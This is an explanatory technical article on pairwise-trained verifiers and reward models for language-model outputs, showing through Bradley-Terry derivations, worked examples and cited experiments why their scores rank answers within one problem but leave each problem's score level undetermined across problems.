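# Why verifiers trained on pairs can rank answers to one problem but not score them comparably across problems

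## Verifiers, pairwise training and the uses of a score

A verifier is a model that takes a problem and a proposed answer and outputs a score meant to track how good or correct the answer is. Developers of large language models use verifiers to choose among several answers to one question, to filter training data and to decide whether an answer is fit to show a user. Many verifiers are produced by pairwise training, in which each example is a pair of answers to the same problem and the model is trained to score the better one higher. A verifier trained this way can rank the answers to one problem, but its scores may not be comparable across problems, because the training does not determine whether a score of 2 on one problem means the same as a score of 2 on another.

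A system has to choose among answers because a language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Two answers sampled for the same problem will differ in wording, often in reasoning, and sometimes in the final answer. Each sampled answer is called a candidate. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) sampled six candidates for each of the 541 problems in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions where a program can check whether an answer follows them. All six candidates passed the strict check on 218 problems, and all six failed on 54. On the other 269, about half of the benchmark, a system's success depends on which candidate it returns.

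The usual way to choose an answer is best-of-N, which samples N candidates for one problem, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a larger N raises the expected score but requires more generation. Whether accuracy also rises depends on the verifier. The paper calls its verifier a reward model, the common name for verifiers trained on human preferences. Its definition requires only that preferable responses get higher scores "for a fixed prompt", where "prompt" means the text of the problem. Scores for two different prompts need not be comparable under this definition.

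A system can also choose without a verifier, by taking a majority vote over the final answers. The vote fails when the correct answer is in the minority, but a good verifier can still find it. On Countdown, a number puzzle, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that choosing among 32 candidates with a verifier instead of by majority vote cut the error rate from 24.7 to 3.1 percent. These figures cover only problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, since on the rest every method of choosing does equally well.

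### Training on pairs

Training pairs have two main sources. The first is people comparing candidates. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on learning from human feedback, describes how this worked for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked between 4 and 9 candidates for each problem, and a ranking of K candidates yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each problem produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, InstructGPT's developers kept all the pairs from one problem in the same training batch and averaged their losses, which stopped problems with many candidates from dominating.

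The second source requires a way to check answers but no human preferences. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled solutions to mathematics and programming problems and labelled each one by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running test cases. It then drew training pairs from these solutions. Any correct solution can be paired with any incorrect solution to the same problem, so if 10 of 16 solutions are correct, 60 pairs are available. Papers have sometimes classified verifiers trained this way as "outcome reward models". Lambert objects that they are still ordinary pairwise models, whatever the source of the labels. He is right as far as the meaning of their scores is concerned, because that depends on the loss.

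The loss nearly always comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i a strength pᵢ > 0 and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = e^(sᵢ), turns this into

P(candidate 1 beats candidate 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training searches for the verifier whose scores make the observed preferences most probable, which is the same as minimising, averaged over all pairs,

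pairwise loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋),

with s₊ the score of the better candidate, s₋ that of the worse, and log the natural logarithm. Suppose the better candidate scores 2 and the worse one 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731, or about 0.313. Had the verifier scored them the other way round, the difference would be −1, the probability about 0.269 and the loss about 1.313. Only the difference enters the calculation, so scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.313.

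Pointwise training works on one candidate at a time. Each candidate carries its own label z, 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and the usual loss is the binary cross-entropy

pointwise loss = −[z log σ(s) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(s))].

Here σ(s) is the model's probability that the candidate is correct. A score of 2 means a probability of about 0.881. The loss is then about 0.127 if the candidate is correct and about 2.127 if it is wrong, and computing it requires no second candidate. Where the labels are ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, developers commonly replace the cross-entropy with the squared error between score and rating, which also depends on the level of the score.

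Pointwise training is the older practice for mathematics. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for sampling many solutions and ranking them with a verifier. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Cobbe's team trained the verifier to classify single solutions as correct or incorrect, alongside the ordinary language-modelling objective. Lambert adds that this verifier made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the solution, while a typical pairwise model gives one score at the end.

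The two losses can use the same data. Given 16 solutions, each marked right or wrong, a developer may train on the 16 marks or on the pairs they generate. The pairs record only which solutions beat which. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a textbook-style guide, concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" and that an application that needs probabilities must add a calibration step to convert the scores.

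### One recipe from sampling to selection

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a hidden-state reward model, a pairwise verifier for mathematics that is small enough to follow from end to end. It takes as input the generator's hidden states, the vectors that the language model already computed while writing the candidate, whereas most verifiers read the candidate's text afresh.

The recipe starts by sampling 64 candidate answers to each training problem from a frozen generator. In the main experiments, the generator is one of four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training sets are small, with 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 150 problems each from the harder MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and 20 from the AIME competition.

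To label each candidate, a program extracts its final answer and compares it with the known one, allowing for differences in format. A language model that is given the known answer then checks every candidate the program could not confirm as correct. This second check changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels. Of those changes, 7,650 were from incorrect to correct, mostly for right answers written in a form the program could not match. Such errors matter more than their 3 percent share suggests, because a correct candidate mislabelled as incorrect becomes the losing side of a pair with every candidate labelled correct for the same problem.

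The verifier takes the hidden states from the end of each reasoning step, passes them through a two-layer Transformer of roughly 2 million parameters, averages the result over the steps and reduces it to a single number. For the loss, Li and Zhu compare every correct candidate with every incorrect one to the same problem and average:

loss for one problem = (1 / (|P| |N|)) Σ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), summed over all i in P and j in N,

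where P is the set of correct candidates, N the set of incorrect ones, and |P| and |N| are their sizes. The term inside the sum is the pairwise loss from above in another notation, since −log σ(d) equals log(1 + e^(−d)). A problem with 40 correct candidates out of 64 supplies 960 pairs and a problem with a single correct one supplies 63, but the division by |P| |N| gives both problems the same weight. Two correct candidates never meet, so the loss does not ask for any order between them.

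When a problem's 64 candidates are all correct or all incorrect, they supply no pairs, so Li and Zhu drop the problem from the loss. This does not harm ranking, but it discards the clearest evidence in the data set about the level of scores. A pointwise loss would have used those labels. The easiest and hardest problems therefore have no direct influence on the trained verifier, which will still score candidates for similar problems when it is used.

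Training runs for 1,000 steps on batches of eight problems. The loss never compares candidates for different problems, even though they share a batch. Li and Zhu also trained the same network with the pointwise cross-entropy, but kept the pairwise loss because the network selected answers better with it.

At test time, the generator writes eight candidate answers to an unseen problem, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family, as the generator on GSM8K, at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 72.2 percent of problems, and the verifier chose a correct one for 48.4 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 96.0 and 88.3 percent. A perfect ranking would close the gap between the two figures. Adding candidates helped little. In a test with the Qwen3 generators on GSM8K and MATH-500, going from 8 to 64 candidates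 raised accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Li and Zhu also measure ranking quality by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. They compute it within each problem and then average over problems. Training, selection and evaluation therefore all compare candidates for the same problem, which is the right design for a best-of-8 system.

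### Comparing within a problem and across problems

The same scores can mislead when used to compare answers to different problems. Suppose two problems have two candidates each, scoring 3 and 1 on the first problem and 2 and 0 on the second. Best-of-2 picks the candidates scoring 3 and 2. Adding 4 to both scores on the second problem makes them 6 and 4, and best-of-2 still picks the same two candidates. But the shift changes the result if the task is to keep the best two of all four candidates, perhaps for a training set. Before the shift, one candidate from each problem is kept, and after it both come from the second.

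Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sort the uses of a score by whether such a shift can change the result. No such shift changes a comparison between two candidates for one problem or a best-of-N selection. Nor does it change a comparison of two language models by their average scores, provided that both answer the same problems and one verifier scores them all. It can change which candidates are kept when selecting the top fraction of a pool that spans many problems, or when accepting every candidate above one global threshold. Most uses outside best-of-N depend on one of these two operations.

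Data filtering is the clearest example of the first, called pooled selection. In their main experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pool four responses to each of 378 problems and keep the highest-scoring 30 percent, or 454 responses. The selection need not take equally from each problem. If the verifier gives higher scores to responses to some kind of problem for reasons unrelated to quality, those responses will be overrepresented in the filtered set.

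A system needs a threshold when it must decide whether an answer is good enough to use at all. Best-of-N always returns an answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that on a hard problem this answer may be the "least bad" of many poor candidates, and that pairwise data cannot show this, since the preferred member of a pair may itself be unacceptable. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that best-of-N let through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They want a customer-service chatbot to hand the query to a human agent when no candidate meets the threshold. Using the same threshold for every query means comparing scores across problems.

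A system can use the same score to save computation by sampling candidates one at a time and stopping at the first whose score passes a threshold, rather than always sampling N. Easy problems should then use few samples and hard ones many. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* tests such a rule. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, reject a fixed threshold. They scored responses to 100 problems with the same reward model and found that the median score varied widely across problems. A threshold that the first sample passes on one problem may be higher than any candidate's score on another, however good the candidates are. Their method sets a separate target for each problem, based on the scores of that problem's candidates.

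Routing, the choice of which language model should handle a problem, can involve comparing scores within one problem or across problems. Some routers work as a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if the score of its answer falls below a threshold. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, instead built a router that predicts from the problem alone what average score each model's answers would earn, then picks the model with the highest prediction. That choice compares models on one problem, so adding a constant to all scores for the problem would not change it. But the predictions have to carry over from the training problems to new ones, and the pairwise loss, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues note, allows "an arbitrary prompt-dependent value" in every score. In principle, then,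 the average score on a new problem need not be learnable. In practice, they found that a simple linear model could predict a good part of it.

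## Why a pairwise loss leaves each problem's score level undetermined

The arbitrary value that Hasanaliyev and colleagues found in every score arises because the pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores, and both scores always belong to the same problem. Take any verifier s and any function c that assigns a number to each problem, and define a second verifier by s′(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x). For a better candidate y₊ and a worse candidate y₋ to problem x,

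s′(x, y₊) − s′(x, y₋) = [s(x, y₊) + c(x)] − [s(x, y₋) + c(x)] = s(x, y₊) − s(x, y₋).

The two verifiers have the same loss on every pair, so they have the same total loss however the developer weights the pairs. The problem offset, c(x), can be any number. It could be 5 on every geometry problem and −5 on every algebra problem, or an unrelated random number for each problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who give this proof in an appendix, add that the offset may also depend on something the candidate answers to a problem share, because it cancels as long as it is the same for both answers in a pair.

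More comparisons within problems cannot distinguish two verifiers whose scores differ only by a constant offset for each problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that two reward functions differing by a prompt-dependent constant induce exactly the same Bradley-Terry preference probabilities. The two verifiers therefore make identical predictions for every possible comparison within a problem, including those outside the training set. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it imply the same distribution of data, as is true of each problem's offset.

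The result does not depend on the logistic function either. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a wider family of comparison models in which the probability of an outcome depends only on a difference of scores. Some use a different curve, some allow ties, and some record how much one item beat the other by. An offset added to every score for a problem cancels in all of them. It also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings by picking items in order from the top, each with probability proportional to e^s among those that remain. Asking labelers to rank answers or say how strongly they prefer one therefore gives more information about the gaps between scores but none about the offset.

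For a pair with score gap d, gradient descent pushes the better answer's score up in proportion to 1 − σ(d) and the worse answer's score down by the same amount. At a gap of 1, the pushes are +0.269 and −0.269, which sum to zero. All scores come from the same network weights, so a step that widens one gap can also raise or lower all of a problem's scores, but the loss neither rewards nor penalises that shift.

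A pointwise loss does penalise it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error over one problem's candidates into two parts:

mean squared error = (spread of the errors around their average) + (average score − average rating)².

Mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean. Adding the same offset to all of a problem's scores changes only the second term. Suppose two candidates have ratings of 4 and 2 and the verifier scores them 3 and 1. Both errors are −1, so the variance is 0 and the squared mean is 1. Adding 1 to both scores reduces the mean squared error to 0 but leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

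### The comparison graph

The number of undetermined constants in the scores can be counted with a graph in which each candidate is a node and an edge joins any two candidates compared in the data. The score gaps along a path add up to the gap between its ends. In a connected graph, fixing one node's score therefore fixes all the others, so the scores are unique up to one additive constant. For example, a Bradley-Terry model can place tennis players from different generations on one scale when a chain of shared opponents links them.

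Pairwise training provides no such chain between problems, because every edge joins two candidates for the same problem. The graph therefore splits into separate components, at least one for each problem, and each component has its own free constant. Li and Zhu's 500 training problems from GSM8K, with 64 candidates each, make a graph with 32,000 nodes and at least 500 free constants. A problem with both correct and incorrect candidates forms a single component, because every correct candidate has an edge to every incorrect one. If all 64 candidates are correct, there are no edges, and each candidate is a separate component.

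Problems whose sampled solutions are all correct or all incorrect are common. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, dropped every such problem, as Li and Zhu did, when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter pairwise verifier for mathematics. For validation, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 250 problems from each of four generators, which made 1,000 groups. Only 691 groups contained both correct and incorrect solutions, so the other 309 supplied no pairs.

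A connected graph does not guarantee finite scores. Ford gave the full condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) restates it. Once a constraint has removed the free constant, a unique finite best fit exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first. Equivalently, if each edge is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, every node can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

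The condition can fail because two groups were never compared or because one group never beat the other. Wu and colleagues consider it more reasonable to analyse the groups separately in either case. Candidates for different problems are never compared, and within a problem labelled by correctness, an incorrect candidate never beats a correct one. If every candidate had its own adjustable score, the loss would keep falling as the gap between correct and incorrect candidates grew, so no finite gap would be best. But a real verifier computes scores from shared weights, and candidates that look alike to it will be correct in some cases and incorrect in others. These mixed outcomes keep the gaps finite, but they don't constrain the offsets, which cancel before the loss is computed.

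Statisticians usually remove a free constant by convention, either setting one item's score to zero or requiring all scores to sum to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend the second because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. A graph with 500 components, one per problem, needs 500 such constraints. Requiring each problem's scores to average zero would determine every score uniquely, but it would imply that the average candidate answer to a hard problem is as good as the average candidate answer to an easy one.

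Some training recipes include a convention of this kind without presenting it as one. Montgomery and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared size of the scores to the pairwise loss, to keep the scores centred around zero. For given gaps between a problem's scores, the penalty is smallest at the offset that makes them average zero, regardless of how good the candidates are.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) fixes each problem's score level through its formula for the score. The method trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate verifier, and scores an answer y to a problem x as s = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a positive constant. Two reward functions are equivalent under the paper's definition, as restated in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All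 Alignment* (2023), if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The formula picks one reward function from each equivalence class. Since the probabilities π(y | x) sum to 1, the average of e^(s/β) over the starting model's answers equals 1 for every problem, regardless of how often the starting model solves it.

### How a problem's difficulty drops out

The offset has a natural interpretation when the labels record correctness. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, given what the verifier can tell from its text. The odds are p / (1 − p), and their logarithm, the log-odds, can be any real number. Write the log-odds as

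log(p / (1 − p)) = s(x, y) + a(x),

where a(x) is the same for all candidates to a problem. It is high when the problem is easy and low when it is hard.

Now take two candidates whose correctness is independent given the problem. Candidate 1 alone is correct with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and candidate 2 alone with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. A training pair exists only when exactly one of them is correct. Under that condition, the chance that it is candidate 1 equals

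p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

Dividing top and bottom by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) turns this into a ratio of odds:

e^(s₁ + a) / [e^(s₁ + a) + e^(s₂ + a)] = e^(s₁) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)] = σ(s₁ − s₂).

The factor e^a appears in every term and cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry probability. A verifier trained on pairs of correct and incorrect candidates therefore estimates the log-odds of correctness with the problem's difficulty removed.

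Medical statisticians use the same cancellation in conditional logistic regression for matched data. Researchers may match each patient with a healthy person of the same age from the same town, then look for exposures that distinguish the two. The method estimates the effect of an exposure without estimating each pair's baseline risk, which is convenient when there are thousands of pairs. It cannot estimate the effect of age, because both members of a pair are the same age. Problem difficulty plays the same role as age for a verifier trained on pairs, because both answers in a pair respond to the same problem.

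The original labels do contain information about difficulty, in the number of correct candidates. The probability of a full set of labels is the probability of that number multiplied by the probability, given the number, of which candidates are the correct ones. If m candidates out of 64 are correct, the second factor is

e^(sum of the scores of the m correct candidates) / Σ e^(sum of the scores in a set),

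with the sum in the denominator running over all sets of m candidates. An offset c multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(mc), so it cancels here too. Difficulty survives only in the first factor, and pairwise training leaves that factor out. A problem with 60 correct candidates and 4 incorrect ones yields 240 pairs. So does a problem with 4 correct and 60 incorrect.

The independence assumption often fails in mathematics, because two candidates with different final answers cannot both be correct when the problem has one right answer. In that case, if one of the two is correct, it is candidate 1 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), and the best-fitting score is log p plus an offset instead of the log-odds plus an offset. This changes what a gap between two scores means, but the offset is still undetermined because it cancels in both formulas.

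### An easy problem and a hard one

Suppose an easy problem has three candidate answers with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 of being correct, and a hard problem has three with probabilities 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. A verifier that scores each candidate by its log-odds of being correct would be ideal for every purpose. A second verifier starts from the same scores but subtracts about 2.20 (ln 9) from each one on the easy problem and adds the same amount to each one on the hard problem.

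| Problem | Chance correct | Score of the first verifier | Score of the second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Easy | 0.60 | 0.41 | −1.79 |
| Hard | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.81 |
| Hard | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 0.02 | −3.89 | −1.69 |

Within each problem, the score gaps between candidates are the same for both verifiers. For example, when the easy problem's best candidate is correct and its worst is not, both verifiers have a gap of 2.54 and a loss of 0.076. Yet the second verifier scores the hard problem's best candidate, which is probably wrong, higher than the easy problem's best, which is almost certainly right.

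The pairs from the two problems look nearly alike. On the easy problem, where the candidates have chances of 0.95 and 0.60 of being correct, exactly one is correct with probability 0.41, and it is the stronger candidate in 93 percent of those cases. On the hard problem, where the chances are 0.20 and 0.02, exactly one is correct with probability 0.21, and it is the stronger candidate in 92 percent of those cases. A developer who saw only the winners and losers could hardly tell the two problems apart, although the easy problem's weaker candidate is three times as likely to be correct as the hard problem's stronger one.

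Best-of-3 returns the same two candidates under either verifier. When the task is to keep the best two of all six, the first verifier keeps the candidates whose chances of being correct are 0.95 and 0.90, and the second keeps those with chances of 0.95 and 0.20. The expected number of correct answers falls from 1.85 to 1.15. Accepting every candidate that scores above 0.5 selects the same two sets, so the drop is the same. Larger offsets do more damage. Raising the hard problem's scores by more than 6.84 relative to the easy problem's puts all three hard candidates above all three easy ones, and the pairwise loss still does not change.

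Pointwise labels would reveal the second verifier's error. Applying σ to its score of 0.81 for the hard problem's best candidate gives a 69 percent chance of being correct, but the true chance is 20 percent. The expected cross-entropy for that candidate is 1.02, compared with 0.50 for the first verifier.

### Which decisions an offset can change

The table extends Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's list of the uses that an offset can and cannot change.

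| Use of the scores | Effect of an offset | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two candidates to one problem, and measuring accuracy on such pairs | None | The gap stays the same |
| Best-of-N | None | All N scores move together |
| Softmax over one problem's candidates | None | e^c cancels between numerator and denominator |
| Voting by average score per answer | None | Every answer's average moves by c |
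| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model | None on the optimal model | Every possible model gains the same amount on that problem |
| Voting by summed raw score per answer | Can change the chosen answer | An answer that n candidates share gains n × c |
| Accepting candidates above one threshold | Can change which candidates pass | Scores move while the threshold stays |
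| Pooled selection | Can change the selected set | Whole problems move up or down the common order |
| Reading σ(s) as a probability | Changes the probability | σ(s + c) differs from σ(s) |

The softmax in the third row converts scores into shares that sum to 1, so candidate i gets the share e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ). The conditional probability from the previous section takes this form when exactly one candidate is correct. A share of 0.9 means the candidate is far better than its rivals if one of the candidates must be right. It does not mean the candidate has a 90 percent chance of being right, because all the candidates may be wrong.

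Developers had little reason to worry about offsets because reward models came into wide use for reinforcement learning. In the usual set-up, a language model is trained to earn high scores while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. An offset adds the same constant to every possible model's average score on a given problem, so the best model stays the best. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves this as a lemma and concludes that any reward function from the right equivalence class will do, which is correct for reinforcement learning.

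Adding the same constant to all of a problem's scores can change the winner of a vote by summed scores, even though this method never compares candidates across problems. Montgomery and colleagues test the method, which they call weighted self-consistency. It groups a problem's candidates by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose five candidates give answer A and score 0.2 each, two give B and score 1 each, and one gives C and scores −0.5. The totals are 1, 2 and −0.5, so B wins. Adding 1 to every score makes the totals 6, 4 and 0.5, so A wins. Subtracting 3 from every original score makes them −14, −4 and −3.5, so C wins. With a large positive constant, the method becomes a majority vote, and with a large negative one, it chooses the answer with the fewest candidates.

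Passing each score through σ before adding makes every total positive, but the result still depends on the offset c. When c is large and positive, every σ(s + c) is close to 1, so the method again amounts to counting votes. When c is large and negative, σ(s + c) is close to e^(s + c). The common factor e^c doesn't affect which answer wins, and high-scoring candidates dominate the totals.

Montgomery and colleagues also test pessimistic verification, which averages the scores of candidates that share an answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer candidates. The penalty depends only on the numbers of candidates, so an offset raises all answers equally and B wins in every version of the example. With 32 candidates per problem, summing and pessimistic verification came within 0.6 percentage points of each other on all four benchmarks, and both beat a plain majority vote.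 On the 2025 AIME competition problems, summing reached 68.8 percent, pessimistic verification 69.1 and the majority vote 66.6. Training also penalized squared scores, which may have kept the offsets too small to matter. Without that training penalty, offsets could be large enough to change which answer wins when a developer sums the scores.

### Would more data or a larger model help?

More data does not determine the score levels if every comparison is between answers to the same problem. Wu and colleagues prove that estimated Bradley-Terry scores converge to the true ones as the number of judges grows, provided that the fit is unique. In their set-up, each pair of items is compared with a fixed frequency. If that frequency is zero for every pair that spans two problems, the comparison graph stays disconnected however many judges there are, so the fit is never unique. More pairs within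 a problem make the estimated score differences between its answers more precise, but each new problem adds another free constant.

The proof treats a verifier as an arbitrary function, but a real network may be unable to add an arbitrary offset to its scores for each problem. For example, a verifier that reads only the answer would give "42" the same score everywhere. This would connect all the problems in the graph that have "42" among their candidates, so their score levels could no longer shift independently. But those levels would rest on the false assumption that "42" is an equally good answer to every question. A model's limits can therefore determine the score levels, but whether the levels are correct depends on how well those limits match the facts.

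Larger models have fewer such limits, so in principle they leave more offsets undetermined. Models that describe preference in more detail also leave more undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies verifiers that output an average score and a standard deviation for each candidate, to represent disagreement among labelers. Its first proposition shows that preference pairs still leave the level undetermined. They also leave the scale undetermined, because multiplying all averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged.

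Adding the problem's features as inputs does not by itself determine the score level. The comparison models with additional features in the survey by Fang and colleagues use only the difference between the two items' features. A feature of the problem, such as its subject or length, is the same for both candidates, so it cancels. In a linear verifier, the weight on such a feature could take any value without affecting the loss. A neural network can combine the feature with properties of the candidate, and the loss does constrain those combinations, but it does not constrain a part of the score that depends on the problem alone. The score levels of trained networks still carry some information about quality, for reasons outside the pairwise loss.

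Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the objection on a small scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, using either the Bradley-Terry loss or a squared-error loss on the ratings of the same responses. They trained each version five times. They then used each model's scores to select the top 30 percent of the response pool from the main experiment, which human raters had scored for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

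| Training loss | Average rating selected, 0.6 billion parameters | Average rating selected, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| Squared error on ratings | 3.20 | 3.22 |

Random selection gives 2.83. Nearly tripling the size of the Bradley-Terry model gained 0.05 points, while replacing the pairwise loss with a loss on ratings gained about 0.2 at either size, so the small model trained on ratings selected better responses than the larger one trained on pairs. Worse ranking within problems does not explain the difference at the larger size. When the two 1.7-billion-parameter models chose the best of four responses to each problem, their results differed by only 0.016 points, too little to distinguish from zero, but in pooled selection they differed by 0.18. Results from two small models do not show how score levels behave at 70 billion parameters.

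Comparisons between different problems, or labels on single candidates, do determine the level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses labels called anchors, which give the probability that a single response's quality exceeds a fixed threshold. It proves that two thresholds are enough to determine both the average score and the standard deviation for all the responses that the data cover. In the paper's simulation, the model with two anchors recovered both quantities, but the models trained only on preferences did not.

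## What the gap between two scores means

Because offsets cancel within a problem, the gap between two scores could carry more information than which answer is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model it does. If P is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer, solving P = σ(d) for the gap d gives

d = log(P / (1 − P)).

The gap between two scores is the model's log-odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, 1 means 73 percent, 2 means 88 percent and 3 means 95 percent. Gaps add up, so if answer A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the model predicts that 88 percent of labelers prefer A to C.

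The gap between two scores measures how consistently labelers prefer one answer to the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly every labeler prefers the clean version, so the gap should be large even though the improvement is tiny. If half the labelers love an essay and the other half dislike it, the gap between its score and that of a bland alternative should be close to zero.

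Labels that record correctness raise a similar problem. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem, the score gap between the best and worst candidates was about 2.5 on both. But choosing the best candidate instead of the worst raises the chance of a correct answer by 35 percentage points on the easy problem and 18 on the hard one. Converting a score gap into a gain in accuracy also requires the level of the scores, which pairwise training does not determine.

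### When the gap is a log-odds

Suppose a share q of labelers prefers the first of two answers. The expected loss on that pair is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)).

Let d be the gap between the two scores and q the share of labelers who prefer the first answer. The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q. If three in four labelers prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.10. A verifier learns this gap only if the training labels preserve the disagreement between labelers, one score per answer can reproduce all the preference shares, and training ends near the minimum of the unmodified loss.

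A single score per answer can't always reproduce the share of labelers who prefer one answer to another. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match each of these shares, a Bradley-Terry verifier would need a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, but the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must sum to zero. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

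Data preparation often removes disagreement between labelers by reducing several votes to one majority label, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Suppose three labelers vote independently and each has a 75 percent chance of preferring the first answer. The majority prefers it 84 percent of the time, so training on majority labels gives a best gap of 1.69, compared with 1.10 for individual votes. Random labelling errors, by contrast, shrink gaps. If 5 percent of labels are flipped, even an answer that always deserves to win appears to win only 95 percent of the time, and the best gap is 2.94. Neither change affects which answer scores higher.

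Some developers change the loss. One variant subtracts a margin m from the gap before applying σ, with a larger m for pairs in which one answer is much better. The best gap is then the log-odds plus m, so σ(d) no longer gives the preference probability. Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with a slightly lower value that the developer chooses. A value of 0.95 limits the best gap for a pair with a unanimous preference to 2.94.

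### Gaps that keep growing

With correctness labels, gaps stay finite only if the network fails to separate some correct answers from incorrect ones. A large network trained on a small data set may separate every training pair, and then a larger gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If a linear layer computes the final score, doubling its weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss without changing any ranking.

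The size of the gaps then depends on when training stops. The gradient that widens a gap d is proportional to 1 − σ(d), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. A gap that starts at 0 and widens at exactly this rate reaches about 2.2 after 10 units of training time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. These gaps correspond to probabilities of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. The data stayed the same throughout, so the extra confidence comes entirely from longer training.

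A penalty on large scores stops the gap from growing indefinitely, but the size of the gap then depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the developer adds λ(s₊² + s₋²) to the loss on a pair that the verifier can always separate. The gap d that minimises the loss satisfies 1 − σ(d) = λd. It is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001, which correspond to probabilities of 84, 97 and 99.5 percent that the preferred answer is better. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues train for a single pass over the data, a common practice in reward modelling to avoid overfitting, and any such stopping rule partly determines how large the gaps are.

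The wording of the answers matters too. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse a verifier that turns each answer into a vector h, its representation, and computes the score as w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. For the weights w, the size of the gradient on one pair is

(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h₊ − h₋‖,

where h₊ and h₋ are the representations of the better and worse answers. The first factor measures how far the predicted preference is from certainty. The second is the distance between the representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only that the same product, times a constant, is an upper bound, and the proof assumes that the network is sufficiently smooth.

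A correct program and a copy with one logical error usually lie closer together than a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs for testing reward models. Among pairs with similar score gaps, updates still grew with distance.

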